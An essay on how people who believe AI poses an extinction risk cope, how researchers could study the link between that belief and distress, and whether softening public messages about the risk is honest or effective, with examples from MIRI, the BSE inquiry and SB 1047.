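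Some people have given up on saving for retirement but still work full time on the risk from AI. At a party in 2022, a researcher who was trying to keep superintelligent AI under control told tobyj that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The researcher was cheerful all the same. He planned to build a small AI that people could verify and use it to check a huge one, which he compared to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla.

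Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes several people who had changed their plans for different reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because he wanted money he could reach in a disaster. Joshua Clymer had left Columbia University to work at the centre while he could still help, and did not expect to go back. Sharon Korinek, a former finance executive, had not returned to office work because she did not see the point. She and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were taking a very expensive holiday and had no college fund for their two children. Sharon Korinek comes closest to passivity, but she expected machines to outthink most people, which could make a degree worthless even if they killed no one.

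A neglected pension is weak evidence of what someone forecasts. Suppose a 30-year-old saves £100 and it grows by 3% a year above inflation, so that after thirty years it is worth about £243 in today's money. If she thinks she has a 25% chance of dying before she can spend it, the expected value is still about £182. It falls below £100 only if she puts that chance above about 59%. A person who stops saving may be that pessimistic, or may expect AI to make everyone rich, or may want the £100 now. Several people who commented on tobyj's essay were still paying into their pensions. One recommended that people working to prevent a catastrophe think of the money as a performance bonus.

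tobyj wondered about stopping and also went on working. In June 2023 about 70 people came to an event on AI governance that tobyj had organised in London. As they arrived, they stuck notes on a graph to show how likely they thought a catastrophe was and when they expected human-level AI. The largest cluster was around 25% in about twenty years, and the next largest was around 75% in about seven. tobyj looked at the second cluster, felt a pang of fear, and walked to the front to introduce the first speaker.

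So at least some people who accept the conclusion are active, some of them frightened and others cheerful. People who accepted it and then did nothing are harder to count, because surveys of people who work on existential risk leave out almost all of them.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start with everyone who applies for an AI safety fellowship in a given year, before anyone knows who has a place. For comparison, they would need people applying for equally short posts in a less frightening subject, such as plant biology. Every three months for two years, they would ask both groups about their mood, their hours, how long their money would last, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Each explanation predicts something different:

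| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The belief causes distress | Mood worsens after someone's estimate of the risk rises, even if their job stays the same |
| Distress encourages the belief | Mood worsens first, and the estimate rises afterwards |
| The job causes distress | Both groups feel worse as their contracts run out, whatever they think about AI |
| The field attracts anxious people | The AI safety applicants are more anxious from the start, and the gap does not grow |

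One piece of news can change a person's estimate and mood in the same week, so the order of events would not be conclusive, but experiments within the study would help. A funder could randomly give some fellows a year's money and others three months' money at a time. If the people with a year's money were much happier, insecurity would be part of the problem. To test whether the belief itself affects mood, researchers could invite a random half of the applicants to a short course taught by well-informed people who think the risk is low. If the course lowered their estimates and their mood improved, the belief had probably been hurting them. The exercise trial that a commenter suggested to Valentine would test the reverse, whether mood affects belief. Each comparison would need about 175 people per group for a good chance of detecting a modest difference in mood (0.3 standard deviations),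 which is feasible in a field with more than 2,000 fellowship places a year.

Applicants have already decided to do something, so studying them could not show how often the belief makes people passive. To measure that, researchers would have to find members of the public who had recently become convinced, perhaps by asking a large survey panel the same question about AI every few months. They would then ask these people what they had done about it, and keep paying them to answer even after they had lost interest in the subject.

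## Whether softening the message is honest, and whether it works

A writer who worries about making readers miserable or passive could make the message less grim. Whether that is honest depends on how the writer does it, because bad news can be made easier to hear without hiding any of it. Softening a message means making it less upsetting by understating or omitting what its author believes.

### Emphasis and deception

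A simple test of honesty is to compare what the author believes with what a careful reader would think the author believes. Suppose an author thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will cause human extinction and knows of no safety plan that is likely to work.

| What the author does | What a careful reader concludes about the author's view | Softening? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the reasons before giving the 60% | 60% | No |
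| Writes calmly and kindly | 60% | No |
| Waits for a better moment to tell a grieving friend | Nothing yet | No |
| Adds that a treaty would help, and says whom to write to | 60%, and letters may help | No, if the author thinks so |
| Writes only that extinction "can't be ruled out" | Perhaps 1% or 5% | Yes |
| Gives the 60% but describes only the promising research | 60%, but someone has a good plan | Yes |
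| Adds that people always find a way in the end | Much less than 60% | Yes |

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* passes this test because it accepts Yudkowsky's forecast for the sake of argument and changes only the attitude he recommended. Nate Soares made a similar distinction in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He accused many people who understand the danger of being cowardly when they talk about it, but specified in a footnote that he meant what they say, not their tone. In *Tensions in Truthseeking*, Raymond Arnold, who started the solstice gatherings, contrasted watering an idea down for the masses with learning to explain it in the listener's own language.

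Tone can also mislead by making people too alarmed. An author who sounds completely sure of a disputed estimate makes the dispute look settled. Soares advised people to treat extinction from AI as an obvious and serious threat, because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed. One commenter agreed about the shame but thought it was a mistake to act as if something is obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience.

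Another commenter objected to MIRI telling the public its own very high estimate. If some experts say 99% and others say 1%, the commenter argued, a speaker can report that range, which is alarming enough and easier to defend. This is honest as long as listeners understand that the range describes expert opinion. If the speaker believes 95% and lets people think he believes 50%, he is softening. He can avoid this by giving both the range and his own number.

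The hardest cases involve what an author leaves out. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, who want to stop progress towards human-level AI, wrote that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying", whatever the intention. They were criticising people who privately thought that all such progress should stop but publicly praised responsible scaling policies, which let companies keep building more powerful models if they meet certain safety conditions. Leahy and Gabe said that, as a result, people kept telling them their view was a minority one even within AI safety.

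One commenter described people in AI policy who worry more about AI taking over than about terrorists using it to design biological weapons, but who talk about the weapons because politicians find that danger easier to believe in. The commenter did not consider this a lie, because these people do think the weapons are a real danger and nobody in politics says everything they believe. The commenter thought it would become a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied a lower risk than they believed.

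That is a reasonable use of the word "lie". But a politician who hears only about weapons will probably conclude that weapons are the main worry, so by the test above this is still softening. The speaker could prevent that conclusion by mentioning that there are bigger dangers to discuss another time.

Another critic doubted that the accused held the beliefs Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. This critic's rough estimate of the chance of doom was 35%. It fell to 25% if the American president ordered a pause in training larger models, to 5% if a good regulator enforced safety conditions, and to 3% if the world stopped all AI-related progress for at least ten years, starting with computer chips. Someone with these estimates can campaign for the regulator without hiding anything important, just as someone can campaign for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be even better.

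*Deep honesty*, a 2024 essay by three anonymous contributors to the EA Forum, sets a higher standard. People who are only "shallowly" honest avoid saying anything they know to be false, but choose which true things to say according to the effect they want. Deeply honest people explain what they actually believe and let listeners decide how to respond. A writer who collects the most frightening true facts about AI, or the most comforting ones, is therefore only shallowly honest. But the essay allows people to speak gently, use simpler words for a child than for an expert, and avoid a topic as long as they admit to avoiding it.

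### Lying for morale

People choose what to work on partly based on how they think things are going, so a comforting falsehood can keep them working on the wrong thing. A LessWrong commenter imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because success would be so valuable. Over the years this person grows more pessimistic but can't bear to give up. If they faced the facts, they might invent a flying car instead. The commenter admitted that knowing the real state of a battle can make people less interested in fighting, but thought that lying for morale made especially little sense in "intellectual wars". Researchers have to find out which plans might work, and false good news about the plans makes that harder.

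Britain's experience with BSE ("mad cow disease") shows how reassurance can mislead people and then damage their trust. According to the BSE Inquiry (2000), the government did not lie. It believed the risk to humans was remote, and it was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But nobody told the public, or the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions, that humans might be at risk. An inspector who thinks a disease harms only cattle has less reason to be strict about what goes into food.

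On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The public felt betrayed and lost confidence in the government's statements about risk. The BSE inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* (2000) described the policy as one of "sedation", meant to prevent panic among consumers and protect beef exports. The officials largely believed what they said. A writer who calms readers with an estimate he privately rejects can expect less forgiveness if they find out. But a writer who confidently predicts a catastrophe that doesn't happen also loses trust.

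Writers may not notice this loss. *Deep honesty* argues that clever readers are particularly good at spotting a sales pitch and have no reason to tell the author. They just leave, so the author loses some of the best potential recruits and learns nothing. This is hard to check, because readers who never noticed the pitch are silent too. The essay's other argument is stronger. An author who considers ten ways of putting something and picks the one that seems likely to have the best effect will probably pick one whose effect he has overestimated, just as the winner of an auction has often overvalued the prize. An author who says what he believes relies less on guessing how strangers will react.

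People also disagree about whether softening wins over politicians. SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, was vetoed by the governor in 2024. In the MIRI essay, Soares recalls advising its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had watered it down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. National politicians were talking about AI regulation as a threat to competition with China or a gift to big companies, and he thought this was natural when a bill supposedly about everyone dying required annual reports. He found such a mismatch "practically" fishy.

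He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both views. His new evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend admitted to being surprised by the endorsements, but was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because frank talk might work in 2025 but not have worked in 2023.

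Soares acknowledged how selective this evidence was. Few celebrities replied when he wrote to them without an introduction, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some officials praised the book privately but would not do so in public. The endorsements show that a blunt message can impress serious people, but not that it can get them to vote for a law, which is much harder than praising a book.

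Even Yudkowsky does not think lying is always wrong. In *Meta-Honesty*, he considers someone who hid a marijuana seller from federal agents last night and whose acquaintance now asks about the evening. He suggests lying only when a normal, highly honest person would, and telling the truth about the kinds of situation in which one would lie. Under this rule, a writer willing to understate the risk to protect morale would have to admit that to anyone who asked. Readers who knew this could take no comfort from the writer's low estimates, so lying for morale works only while readers don't know about the policy.

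### The case for keeping some truths back

In 2014 a LessWrong writer argued that the community overrates truth, and suggested replacing the word with "information" to test whether grand statements about truth still make sense. "Some truths don't matter much" sounds like heresy on a site about reasoning, but hardly anyone would deny that information can be accurate and worthless. The writer also disliked a popular saying that compares spreading less than perfectly accurate beliefs to slashing someone's tyres. Slashed tyres ruin a person's day, while a slightly wrong belief often makes no difference. People also have good reasons to keep some facts private, such as the most they would pay when haggling.

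This is a good argument for silence but a poor one for falsehood. One commenter noticed that the shocking versions of it seem to replace truth with error, and the mild versions to replace it with ignorance. The writer also said that people who don't know the truth can often admit it and live with the uncertainty. So the argument supports a reader who would rather not look up more estimates of doom and a friend who doesn't bring them up, but not an author who believes the risk is 60% and writes 5%. The writer also thought that secrets kept by the powerful deserve extra scrutiny, which would apply to a government or an AI company deciding how much the public should hear about extinction.

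A commenter on the 2014 post had a better example of a useful falsehood. Someone who is five minutes late for everything starts arriving on time after another person secretly sets their watch ahead. This works only because the person who changed the watch knows the right time and exactly how late the owner tends to be. No writer knows how much worry will get a thousand strangers to act without making them miserable. The commenter also saw that the wrong watch would cause trouble if somebody else asked its owner for the time. Readers pass on what they read about AI, so a false reassurance meant for anxious people may reach an official who is deciding whether to regulate AI.

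People also have a duty not to hurt others needlessly. A commenter on *Deep honesty* gave the example of turning down a date because the other person has a large, disfiguring scar on their face. Some people would want to know the reason, but others would only be miserable about something they can't change, so the commenter thought it should be left to the person turned down to ask. A reader who can do nothing about the risk of extinction is in a similar position, but has a stronger claim to know because plans such as having children or saving for old age depend on it. If a frightened friend asks whether everything will be all right, a kind person can say that they don't know, and talk about the rest when the friend feels better.

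### Letting the listener choose

One commenter in the 2011 thread warned people about an upsetting idea and let them choose whether to hear it, but only if they seemed well enough informed, capable of choosing and not too distracted. This respects the listener, but the consent is weak. People can't judge exactly how bad news will be until they hear it, and after such a warning most will be too curious or too worried to refuse. Those who do refuse may lie awake wondering what it was. The speaker can help by naming the subject, such as by asking whether they want to talk about the chance that AI will kill everyone. That gives away the main idea but leaves out the arguments and the numbers, which may be the most distressing part.

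A writer on a public forum doesn't know who is reading, so he can't tell whether someone has just lost a parent or hasn't slept for a week. He also can't notice that a reader is upset and stop. He can put a warning at the top, but other people may quote the worst sentence without it. If he kept quiet whenever one reader might be unable to cope, he would never publish, because a large enough audience always includes someone who can't.

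*I need a protocol for dangerous or disconcerting ideas* (2015) is a LessWrong user's request for help with such ideas. The user had a talent for reasoning into terrifying conclusions, and several ideas from the site had set off a crisis. The latest was that the person who wakes up in the morning might not be the one who fell asleep. The user never gave this more than a 10% chance of being true but was now afraid to go to sleep. Only refuting the idea had ever helped, and nobody seemed willing or able to discuss it properly. The user had written to five or six people about an earlier worry. They suggested asking Yudkowsky, who did not answer.

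The author refused to see a professional or call a hotline, partly out of contempt for psychologists and partly to avoid having to "inflict these ideas on people who are not equipped". A rule meant to protect other people had kept the author from getting help. Several replies recommended treatment for anxiety, and one suggested that fear might be producing the ideas rather than the other way round. Another reader had the same problem and had been scared to mention it on LessWrong in case nobody understood.

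One person thought the community should discuss the general need for a protocol for handling disturbing ideas. It could begin with a few people who had agreed to hear such ideas in private and would know whether anyone had already answered them. The same author had informally tried something like this, asking LessWrong users to discuss an idea in private because it seemed unsafe for the public. At least two people heard it and thought it wasn't dangerous, though one of them still advised against posting it. A protocol would also need to include telling frightened people that they can see a doctor without explaining the philosophy, because a doctor can treat insomnia without having a view on personal identity. Private screening makes sense for a new and obscure idea, but by late 2026 the idea that AI could cause human extinction is much too widely known for that.

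### A thousand readers

To see when softening would produce more action, suppose 1,000 people start reading one of three versions of a post about existential risk. All the numbers are invented.

| | Plain version | Same claims plus a real action | Softened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish reading | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| Accept the conclusion | 120 | 150 | 280 (a weaker claim) |
| Act | 24 | 45 | 14 |
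| Become distressed | 30 | 30 | 14 |

The softened version has the most readers and convinces the most people, but it leads the fewest to act. Only 5% of the people it convinces act, compared with 20% for the plain version and 30% for the version that offers something to do. To match the number who act after reading the plain version, 24 of the 280 people it convinces would have to act, or about 8.6%. To match the version that offers something to do, 45 would have to act, or about 16.1%.

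So the result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of people who accept the weaker claim will act. A low figure is plausible if the author wants people to change careers, since few would do that for a danger that sounds remote. But if the author wants signatures on a petition, even a 5% chance of extinction is reason enough. If people who accept the weaker claim are as likely to act as those who accept the plain one, then 20% of 280, or 56 people, will act, and the softened version will produce more action and less distress. Experiments on fear appeals give some reason to think offering people an effective response helps, but nobody has compared these three versions of a message about extinction.

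An author who softens also risks losing readers' trust. Suppose he plans a second post, and before it appears readers learn that he privately believes something much grimmer. If half as many people act on the second post, softening gets 56 + 28 = 84 people to act, while two honest posts that offer a real action get 45 + 45 = 90. Over two posts, softening gets fewer people to act than honesty if discovery reduces the response by more than about 39%. Over ten posts, a drop of about 22% after the first is enough. If the author is unlikely to be caught, the drop must be larger for softening to do worse on average. This calculation leaves out the harm to other writers, whom readers may also stop trusting.

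Distress is harder to weigh. Let *w* be the number of people acting that would make up for one person becoming distressed. Each version then has a score, the number who act minus *w* times the number in distress:

- Plain: 24 − 30*w*
- Same claims plus a real action: 45 − 30*w*
- Softened, with the original 5%: 14 − 14*w*
- Publishing nothing: 0

With these numbers, softening is never the best choice when the author has a real action to offer. The softened version beats the one with a real action only if *w* is above about 1.94, but its score is negative for any *w* above 1, so an author who cares that much about distress should publish nothing. If there is no real action to offer, softening scores best when *w* is between 0.625 and 1, before counting any loss of trust.

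The right value of *w* depends on what people do and how badly they suffer. Months of anxiety are a lot to suffer for one signature on a petition, but perhaps not for a career spent on a problem that few others can work on. Someone who multiplies every action by 10¹⁷ future lives will set *w* close to zero, and could then justify frightening or deceiving any number of readers for one more donation. The same arithmetic left XiXiDu with no excuse to have fun. The readers' suffering would be real, while the benefit to future people depends on a guess about what one donation can do. An author can also distress fewer readers, without changing any claim, by saying in the first line what the post is about, so that someone already sleeping badly can leave it for another day.
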